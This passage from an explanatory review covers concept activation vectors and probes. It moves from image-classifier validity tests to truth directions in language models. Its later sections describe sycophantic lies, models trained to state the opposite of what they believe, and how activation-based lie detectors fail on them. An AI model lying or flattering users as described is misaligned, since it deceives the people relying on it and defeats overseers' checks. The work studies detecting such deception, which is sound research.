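High accuracy on held-out pictures supports transferability if the pictures come from another source. It doesn't establish alignment, as Pahde and colleagues showed.

Accuracy can also come from memorised associations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with classifiers that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. They also assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A classifier can learn these tags only by recognising individual words. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags.

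| Classifier | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gains 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear classifiers were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

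Control labels for pictures need to be adapted so that they follow a pattern the classifier might exploit. If every picture gets its own random label, no classifier can predict the labels of held-out pictures, and control accuracy will be about 50% for any classifier. If 20 photographers supplied the pictures, the analyst can toss a coin for each photographer to choose one label for all of that person's pictures. High control accuracy would then mean that the classifier can recognise photographers, which matters if some of them supplied mostly striped pictures.

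*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control labels in this way. Its classifiers predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis did better than the shuffled-label control, so they had learned more than position.

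*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to selectivity. Its method scored 74.5% on random word tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it appear the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control labels are meant to measure what the classifier can learn by itself, but random word tags are easier to learn when the network represents which word it is reading. An image network may similarly represent a photographer's style. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to look for a confound, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

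### Sorting pictures and generating them

An analyst can also check which inputs a direction ranks highest. Kim and colleagues sorted held-out pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. Their "CEO" vector ranked pinstripes first among pictures of stripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for their "model women" vector all showed women. Such rankings can reveal associations beyond the intended concept, but they don't show whether those associations came from the examples or from the network.

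Three pictures are too few to judge by, and people easily see what they expect. A better test is to have raters who don't know the concept describe the 50 top-scoring pictures, then compare how often each feature appears there and in the whole collection. Suppose 45 of the 50 are striped and 35 show clothing. If clothing appears in 20% of the collection, and in 20% of its striped pictures, we would expect only about 10 of the 50 to show clothing if the vector tracked stripes alone. The vector does track stripes, but it probably tracks clothing as well.

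Activation maximisation generates an image by starting from a random one and repeatedly changing its pixels to increase the activation along the CAV. Kim and colleagues obtained recognisable patterns for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies. This is some evidence that the CAVs match their intended concepts, since a meaningless vector would be unlikely to produce a corgi. However, a CAV meant for stripes that actually represents striped clothing might also produce an image full of stripes, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect that it also represents clothing. Generated images are therefore better at revealing an unexpected feature than at ruling one out.

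### Other layers and retrained networks

If a network's output depends on stripes, we might expect "striped" CAVs from different layers to have the same effect on it. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs from different layers consistent if, for every input, adding the first to the earlier layer's activations changes the later layer's activations exactly as adding the second to them directly would.

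Real networks can hardly meet this condition. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0, a)$ from an earlier unit $a$. Raising $a$ by 1 raises the later unit by 1 if $a$ was 2, but leaves it unchanged if $a$ was −3, so no single step in the later layer matches the effect in both cases. Nicolson and colleagues proved that exact consistency requires the computation between the layers to be linear, except for a component that repeats with every step along the CAV. In a ResNet-50, "striped" vectors from two layers were more consistent than random vectors, but even a vector optimised to match the earlier one left some error.

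Contradictory TCAV scores are a bigger practical problem. In a network trained on the artificial Elements pictures, "cross" influenced "solid red squares" positively in one layer and negatively in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. In the melanoma network, "ruler" had opposite influences in two layers whose classifiers differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, so accuracy couldn't be used to decide which layer to trust.

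To measure how often layers disagree on the sign, Nicolson and colleagues took the share $q$ of layers whose score was above the average for random CAVs and computed $|2(q - 0.5)|$. This is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. With five layers, random signs would give an average of 0.38. Still, 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet ones were 0.5 or lower.

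Agreement between layers makes a finding less dependent on the analyst's choice of layer. But it is weak evidence that the CAVs match the intended concept, because they all come from the same examples and can contain the same confound.

Retraining the same network can also change the results. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained one network design five times to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrical recordings of the heart. They tested three concepts in each of three layers. In four of the nine combinations, at least one retrained network showed a significant effect opposite in sign to the first network's, even after a check for an obvious confound.

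The study is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it covers one design, 84 recordings and five training runs, and it contains errors. It counts three combinations as replicated, but one was not significant in the first network, so only two qualify under the paper's own rule. The text also mentions one combination in which three retrained networks disagreed with the first, while the table shows two. The individual results do show that reversals can occur, so an analyst should not generalise from one trained network to others of the same design. Both CAVs may be correct when a reversal occurs, since two training runs can produce networks that use a concept differently.

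### Networks with a known answer

Researchers also compare CAVs with what a network is known to use, which none of these tests does. They do this by training networks whose reliance on a concept they can control or measure.

The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues is an early example. They varied how reliable the captions were by replacing correct ones with random words at a different rate for each network. They made "image" CAVs from pictures of each class, and "caption" CAVs from images in which every pixel outside the caption was shuffled.

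For both cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores matched the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. As the training captions became less reliable, accuracy on cucumbers rose, and so did the TCAV score of the image concept. Saliency maps conveyed the same information much less well. Fifty crowd workers who looked at them picked the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

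Kim and colleagues call their ground truth approximate. High accuracy on images without captions shows that a network can classify them from the image alone, but it may still use captions when they are present. Testing the network on a picture of a cucumber captioned "cab" would show whether it relies more on the image or the caption. The concepts were also unusually easy to isolate, because the examples for the cab image concept were themselves pictures of cabs. "Striped" is harder to isolate because it is only one feature of a zebra.

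Rahman and colleagues ran a more demanding test on skin pictures. For each of four features, such as visible blood vessels, they trained four classifiers to detect only that feature. They paired training pictures that differed strongly in the feature but had similar values for six others. They counted TCAV as successful if it ranked the right feature first, significantly above random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings.

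TCAV succeeded for 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed for all four vision transformers and for one of the 12 ResNets. The Captum version, with default settings, failed for all three classifiers the team tried it on. TCAV effects for a classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels were 83% as large as those for the typical melanoma classifier, so a large effect alone didn't show that a network had learned about melanoma.

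A test can pass for the wrong reason, as happened in an earlier version of the experiment. The team had trained a classifier on pictures with high and low values for "blue-whitish veil", a hazy area that dermatologists look for. Nearly all the veil values were close to zero, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels. TCAV still identified "veil" as the classifier's target because the concept examples came from the same labels and had the same confound.

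The preprint's results show that TCAV can miss a known target, particularly in vision transformers, but the success rate may not carry over to other data. The feature values are another network's predictions, the pictures are small, and the TCAV implementation differs from the standard one. The team also knows what it trained each classifier to detect, but not how the classifier detects it.

Experiments with known answers also make the analyst's task easier than it is in practice, because the right concept is always among those tested. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on artificial signals and tested three kinds of explanation, including concept activation. The explanations were ineffective for detecting a signal the user didn't already know about, especially one that was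 hard to see, like a blurred background. A CAV for stripes won't show that a network relies on blur, so the analyst has to think of testing for blur.

### Moving along the direction and removing it

To test whether the network uses a direction, the analyst can change the activations and let the rest of the network compute a new output. One way is to take a step of length $\delta$ along the CAV:

$$h_k(f(x) + \delta v) - h_k(f(x)) .$$

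Conceptual sensitivity measures the same change for a tiny step. A longer step can give a different result if the network responds non-linearly, but it may also produce activations that no real picture would cause. The analyst should try several step lengths and compare the effects with those of random directions.

Pfau and colleagues tested finite steps on a network that detects cancer in tissue images. They had increased the contrast of the cancerous training images so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. For each test image, they measured how much the prediction changed when they altered the contrast by 3%. They then checked whether the CAV could predict which of two images was more sensitive to this change. In an early layer, finite steps ordered 92% of pairs correctly, compared with 45% for TCAV's gradients.

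Step length probably explains little of this gap. The average effect was proportional to the step between 0.1 and 10, so the network responded almost linearly over that range. Even with a step of 0.1, which should behave much like a gradient, the order was right for 81% of pairs. Pfau and colleagues also used different measures for the two methods. They used the change in class probability for their own method and the cosine between the CAV and the gradient for TCAV, which ignores the gradient's steepness. In three later layers, TCAV's result was 68 to 70%.

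The opposite intervention is to remove the direction. Let $\bar a$ be the average activation of the comparison set. The analyst replaces each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a - \left((a - \bar a) \cdot v\right) v ,$$

so that every picture has the same, average position along $v$. If the zebra score falls, the network was using information along that direction.

A network may not use a concept even if a classifier can detect it perfectly from the network's activations. Suppose unit 1 responds to stripes, unit 2 responds to manes, and the zebra score is three times unit 2. The correct CAV for "striped" is (1, 0). Moving the activations along this direction or removing it from them doesn't change the score, because the score depends only on unit 2.

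Now suppose the striped examples were mostly zebras, so the CAV is (0.71, 0.71). The conceptual sensitivity is 2.1 for every picture, a step along the CAV raises the score, and removing the direction lowers the score for pictures with manes. All three results are correct for the vector, but the analyst would wrongly conclude from them that the network uses stripes. Intervening on activations can therefore show that the network uses a direction, but not that the direction has the right label.

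A negative result can also mislead. Suppose two units respond to stripes, with activations of 1 and 1.2 for a zebra, and the score is the larger of the two. If the CAV includes only the first unit, removing the CAV's direction from the activations leaves the score at 1.2, even though the score depends entirely on stripes.

Editing the picture avoids the labelling problem, because the analyst changes the stripes directly. The analyst can also check the CAV's alignment by comparing it with the change that the edit causes in the activations. Pfau and colleagues examined how well any single direction could represent such changes, and reported accuracies of 37 to 84% for contrast and only 24 to 44% for textures, depending on the layer. (Their printed formula, however, gives the error.) If adding stripes changes the activations differently in each picture, even the best CAV will represent those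 changes only roughly.

Edits also need checking. Rahman and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, to vary one skin feature at a time. When they increased pigmentation, a separate network's score for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its score for blue-whitish veil rose by 7.2. Using these edits, they correctly identified the target of all 16 classifiers they had tested with TCAV. Still, a melanoma classifier that responds to the pigmentation edit could be responding partly to veil or colour.

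### An audit of one "striped" direction

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a photograph classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects 60 striped pictures without zebras and 300 random photographs, then computes the difference between the two groups' mean activations in one layer. All the results below are invented.

She starts with the tests that need no new pictures. When she resamples both sets of pictures, the vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.92, so the direction is repeatable. In the t-test against new random pictures, the TCAV score is highly significant. Then she sorts 5,000 unseen photographs by the CAV. Of the top 50, 44 are striped, but 31 show clothing, compared with only 20% of the whole collection. She checks her examples and finds that 60% of the striped pictures show clothing.

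The direction has failed the sorting test, so she doesn't interpret its TCAV score. She replaces the random photographs with unstriped pictures of the same kinds of objects, refits the CAV and starts again.

| Test, in order | Result for the new direction | Conclusion it permits | What a bad result would have meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample both sets and refit | Average cosine similarity of 0.90 | The direction is repeatable for this source | She needs more examples |
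| Try pictures from a second source | AUC of 91%, against 94% for a CAV fitted there | It is transferable to that source | It contains a confound or too much noise |
| Give each kind of object a random label | Accuracy of 58%, against 89% for "striped" | Recognising objects explains little of the accuracy | The classifier may be recognising objects |
| Sort unseen pictures | 43 of the top 50 are striped, and 11 show clothing | There is no sign of the old confound | She needs to rebalance the examples again |
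| Add stripes to 40 pictures | Cosine similarity of 0.75 between the CAV and the average change | It is well aligned for this kind of edit | The label "striped" is misleading |
| Compute the TCAV score, with a permutation test | Score of 0.88, and 4 of 500 shuffled fits are as far from 0.5 | The zebra score usually rises along the direction | There is no clear evidence of an effect in this layer |
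| Remove the direction from 50 zebra pictures | The score falls in 42, and in about 25 for a random direction | The network uses the direction | The network may not use stripes, or may also represent them elsewhere |
| Edit the stripes out of the same zebra pictures | The score falls in 45, and in 8 after a similar edit to the background | The network uses stripes in these pictures | It uses something else that the direction contains |
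| Repeat the TCAV test in four other layers | Three agree, and the earliest does not | The finding holds in most layers | She should report the result for one layer only |

She can answer her original question from the edited zebras, without a CAV. But realistic edits take time, and once she has checked the CAV against them, she can use it on thousands of other photographs. She can report that this network uses stripes to recognise zebras, and that her CAV represents stripes reasonably well in the layer she chose. Without the edited pictures, she could report only that the zebra score depends on a direction that separates striped objects from similar unstriped ones.

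## The same question in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer computes a separate set of activations for each token, so a single sentence gives many points in activation space. An analyst who wants a concept direction must therefore choose a token position as well as a layer. The rest of the procedure is the same as for pictures, except that researchers usually call the classifier a probe. The analyst can then use the direction to detect the concept in new text, or add it to the activations to change what the model writes. Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/*N* law also held in a small language model.

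### True and false statements

Truth is a convenient concept to study because people agree on which simple statements are true. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" differ in one word, so they are almost a matched pair, and an analyst can make hundreds more from a list of cities. The analyst can also change the topic or the grammar without changing what "true" means, so it is easy to test whether a direction transfers to new kinds of statements. A reliable truth direction could also be useful in practice, because it might reveal when a model writes something that it represents as false.

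In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built several sets of such statements for Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They drew the countries in false statements with the same frequencies as those in true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

To choose a token position, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two prompts that ended with a statement to judge. The prompts were identical except that one said Toronto was in Canada and the other said Chicago was. They copied the activations for one token in one layer at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They chose the full stop at the end of the statement. When they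 used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected only which word it was.

An analyst can also make examples by keeping the text the same and changing the instruction before it. They could put the same statement after "Pretend you are an honest person" and after "Pretend you are a dishonest person", then subtract the average activations. The content of the statement cancels, but the vector contains everything the instruction changes, including the presence of the word "dishonest".

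### Statements with "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false with good accuracy, even on topics not seen in training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for an early Llama model with about 30 billion parameters and tested them on statements containing "not". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers, where guessing would give about 50%.

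| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, not negated | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | Other topics, not negated | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | All topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

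An accuracy of 37% is worse than having learned nothing. The probes had apparently picked up a feature that accompanies truth in ordinary statements and falsehood in negated ones. (They were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, so the failure is not peculiar to directions.)

One candidate is association, since "Paris" and "France" are associated even in the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France". Marks and Tegmark found a related pattern in the largest Llama 2 model. The probability it gave to a statement had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

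They addressed this by training on statements together with their opposites, so that a feature of this kind no longer predicts the label. This improved transfer, sometimes to very different material. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary with each of three fitting methods.

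### A general direction and one that reverses

The effect of negation has a simple geometric description. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximate the activations of a statement about topic $i$ as

$$a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

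Going from false to true therefore changes the activations by $2(t_G + t_P)$ in affirmative statements and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ in negated ones. An analyst who uses only affirmative statements gets a vector along $t_G + t_P$. Whether it works on negated statements depends on the dot product

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2 .$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the vector sorts negated statements the wrong way round. If the lengths are equal, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels out of the difference of means and leaves $t_G$.

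| Length of $t_G$ | Length of $t_P$ | Cosine similarity of the affirmative and negated directions, if $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Real models pass through these cases from layer to layer. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured the change in a 32-layer Llama 3.1 model. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Its AUC on negated statements was close to 0% in layers 4 to 10, and it transferred well to them only from the middle layers.

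At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

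The choice of layer can't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the model matters more than the probe, and tests this on Llama models of increasing ability. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to exam and quiz questions.

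The problem persists in newer models. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes trained on simple statements to negated ones in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, which had been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. On average, the probes scored false negated statements higher than true ones, by 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to AUCs of about 18% and 16%. The directions seem to have represented whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not".

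### New topics, harder statements and other instructions

Bürger and colleagues also tested whether directions learned from simple statements detect lies. They gave a Llama 3 model 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem. One researcher sorted the replies by hand, leaving 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Their method combines $t_G$ with a direction for whether a statement is negated, because negated and non-negated statements need different thresholds.

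| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-playing replies |
|---|---|---|
| General truth direction with adjusted threshold | 93.9% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 1.5 |
| Difference of means | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 90.5% ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 79% ± 8 |

Logistic regression was the most accurate on new topics but by far the least accurate of these three methods on replies. An analyst who chose a method by its accuracy on similar statements would therefore have chosen logistic regression. Its accuracy on replies also varied the most when the team refitted it on other random samples of the training data.

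Probes can also transfer poorly to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 57% on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 82%, so the low figure reflects poor transfer as well as a harder task. But longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that sentence length contributed.

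The wording around a statement can also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth directions became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Adding the question sometimes helped transfer. For example, probes trained on sums with one operation had an average AUC of 96% on simple facts without the question and 100% with it. An analyst should therefore fit the direction with the same kind of prompt the model will receive in use.

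Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a measure that follows transfer more closely than cosine similarity does. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) in a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. They then compared the probes' vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ by

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} ,$$

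where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the scores that the two vectors give to the test statements. Suppose a layer has two units with variances 25 and 0.25. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −0.6, but their scores have a correlation of 0.92, because the second unit hardly varies.

The correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC across pairs of training and test sets, including sets about lying, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. Computing the correlation requires a probe fitted to the test set, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. But it would be a sensible replacement for the cosine when comparing, for example, two "rock" vectors from different photograph collections.

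### True, or what people would say

Simple statements can't show whether a direction represents truth or common opinion. Everyone agrees that Paris is in France, so a truth direction and a common-opinion direction would classify that statement the same way. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from "commonly believed". Separating them requires statements on which the facts and common opinion differ.

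| Statement | True? | What many people would say |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | True |
| Paris is in Japan | No | False |
| Bats are blind | No | True |
| Venus is hotter than Mercury | Yes | False |

This makes a disagreement between classifier and label more informative than it is for "striped". Suppose an annotator shares the popular mistake and labels "Bats are blind" as true, but the model represents the statement as false. A direction that tracks what the model represents should then disagree with the label, while one that tracks what a typical person would say should agree with it. An accidental error, such as labeling "Paris is in Japan" as true, doesn't help tell the two directions apart, because both should disagree with the label.

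Accuracy then becomes misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements have wrong labels that match popular opinion. A direction that perfectly tracks truth agrees with 98% of the labels, while one that tracks common opinion agrees with all of them. Levinstein and Herrmann make the general point that when labels are wrong, a probe can do better by detecting what people commonly believe. They also found a doubtful label in the data they used, which marked "Humans have five senses" as true.

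The model may also have learned the popular mistake, in which case even a perfect reading of what it represents would agree with the wrong label. So the analyst needs separate evidence of what the model represents before treating agreement or disagreement with the label as a success.

High accuracy doesn't provide that evidence, because a probe may extract the right answer from activations that the model uses in some other way. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his opinions, and he doesn't act on them.

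### Why consistency is not enough

If human labels are the problem, an obvious idea is to do without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and minimises the sum over all pairs of

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

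The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than the model's knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve zero loss under contrast-consistent search. Let $h$ be 1 if most people would answer "yes" to a question, and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero for every pair. The same is true if $h$ records whether the question has more than ten words. Requiring the probe to obey further laws of probability wouldn't distinguish knowledge from opinion, because coherent opinions obey those laws too.

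The proof shows that such probes exist, not that the fitting procedure will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones without labels. When they added "Banana" to a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes identified perfectly which word had been added.

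In a more realistic version, the text included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. They may not have represented the opinion itself, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word for her opinion matched the proposed answer.

In another experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion of the text in question. In the examples at the start of the prompt, she was always wrong about companies and right about everything else. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the answer that Alice would have given. The fitting criterion thus did not favor the correct answer over a character's.

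Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble with plain factual statements. Their contrast-consistent probes had low loss but were only 50 to 57% accurate. The last-layer probes had an average output of 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so they had mostly learned to detect negation.

### Test data that can tell them apart

TruthfulQA is a natural test because many of its questions involve popular misconceptions that language models tend to repeat. The methods that don't use labels had poor accuracy on these questions with an ordinary prompt. Accuracy improved when Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The higher accuracy doesn't establish which prompt gives a more accurate measure of what the model represents, because the instruction could also make the model represent the views of a careful expert.

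Ying and colleagues built a set of examples that uses the model's own answer as a reference. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, first without any context and then with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a certain answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used cases with the same biography and question in which the user preferred another answer and the model kept its original one.

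Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUC of only 62% on these lies in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, compared with 74% in the corresponding base model. The later training seems to have made the model represent this kind of lying less like other falsehoods. However, switching answers is imperfect evidence of lying, because a model might treat an expert's view as a reason to revise an uncertain answer.

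The researchers also reversed the user's expectations by prompting the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. On this set, a direction for plain truth should have an AUC near 0%, and one for what the user expects should have an AUC near 100%. Existing probes were close to 55%, which fits neither. A probe trained on the reversed set had an AUC of about 28% on ordinary truth, so it had partly learned plain truth with the sign reversed.

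A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But because some labels were reversed, this direction can't simply represent truth. It could represent whether a statement fits what the prompt calls for. With 8,192 units in the layer, it could also combine separate cues for separate sets. A better test would be to train the probe without one kind of lie and then see whether it detects that kind.

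*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they represent as true. The models' reasoning, written before answering, confirmed their hidden beliefs, which also carried over to new tasks. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, detectors based on activations worked better on more capable models, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on truths. The comparison favours this judge because models were selected only if their beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

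A model's answer can disagree with a probe because the model fails to properly use information it contains, rather than because it is lying. In *Represented but misread*, two base models answered "False" to almost every statement, although probes could separate true statements from false ones very well. Further training corrected the answers.

### Adding a direction to change the output

To steer a model, the analyst adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it processes or writes text. Marks and Tegmark did this with truth directions. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word, added the direction to the activations at the end of the statement, and measured how the model's answer changed. In the table, 0 means no effect on false statements, and 1 means the model labeled them true as confidently as it labeled true statements. Model sizes are in billions of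 parameters.

| Training examples | Logistic regression, 13 billion | Difference of means, 13 billion | Logistic regression, 70 billion | Difference of means, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
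| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference of means was more effective in every row, but it was also tested with a longer step. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, one step turned an average false statement into an average true one. For the difference of means, this step is the whole distance between the two averages. For a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to it, the step is $\cos\varphi$ times as long, which is half the length at 60 degrees. The shorter steps may therefore explain some of the gap. In the opposite experiment, which made true statements look false, logistic regression did slightly better than the difference of means in the larger model for both city sets.

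The results depended heavily on the training examples. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but in the smaller model it reduced the steering effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. A direction's accuracy as a detector is therefore a poor predictor of how well it steers.

The training texts for the last row weren't factual statements and differed only in whether the last word was likely. The resulting probes were poor at detecting truth in general, yet the difference of means still had an effect of about 0.7. Likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, so moving towards "likely" could look like moving towards "true". The correlation is −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words, so steering on those would show whether the direction contains likelihood or truth.

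These effects are also averages over many statements, so they can hide statements that moved the wrong way. If steering shifts 80% of the statements by 0.9 and the other 20% by −0.4, the average is still 0.64. This could happen under the formula from Bürger and colleagues if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, because adding $t_G + t_P$ then moves affirmative statements towards "true" and negated ones towards "false".

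An analyst can check for this problem before steering. Suppose there are many matched pairs, and the changes within them have equal length and an average cosine similarity of $c$ to one another. A typical change then has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{c}$ to the difference of means. This is 0.8 when $c = 0.64$, so the difference of means represents most pairs well, but it is only 0.2 when $c = 0.04$, and more examples won't raise it.

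Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth worked better for steering than general ones. Moving along a specific direction increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while moving along the general direction made performance slightly worse. The general direction may be useful for detection even though the model doesn't use it to produce its answers. Reports on steering with either kind of direction should give the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

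### When a model writes the examples

A language model can now write the examples instead of a person. Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write four of their five sets of statements, each with about 600 true and 600 false statements. The researchers specified the kinds of truth and then removed poor or ambiguous statements by hand. People still influence the examples, but by describing what to write and checking the results instead of choosing each one.

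A language model can write 5,000 examples where a person could have collected 50, which cuts the chance variation in their average to a tenth. But the same model then writes every example, and its word choices may differ between true and false statements. If it uses "typically" in 30% of its true statements and 10% of its false ones, the difference of means includes a fifth of the effect of "typically", however many statements the model writes.

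Borderline examples also become rarer, because a model asked for true and false statements will mostly write clear ones and the researchers discard any that are ambiguous. The direction may then look very repeatable without having been tested on borderline cases, so the analyst should ask the model for those separately.

Researchers can use similar methods to find a direction, called a persona vector, for a trait such as flattery. A person describes the trait, and a model writes questions to ask, along with instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. The analyst then subtracts the studied model's average activations during the discouraged replies from those during the encouraged ones. The replies are the studied model's own behaviour, so they are close to what the analyst wants to detect or change. However, every flattering reply follows an instruction to flatter, so the direction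 may partly represent the instruction.

A disagreement with a human label can now also arise because the writing model understood the description differently from the person. To check for this, the person can label a random sample of the examples without seeing which set each belongs to. If her labels differ from the assigned sets on 15 out of 100 examples, she should revise the description before fitting a direction. She should also test the direction on examples that people collected, including flattering replies that no instruction asked for. To measure how much the direction still depends on who describes the trait, two people can describe it independently and compare the resulting directions.
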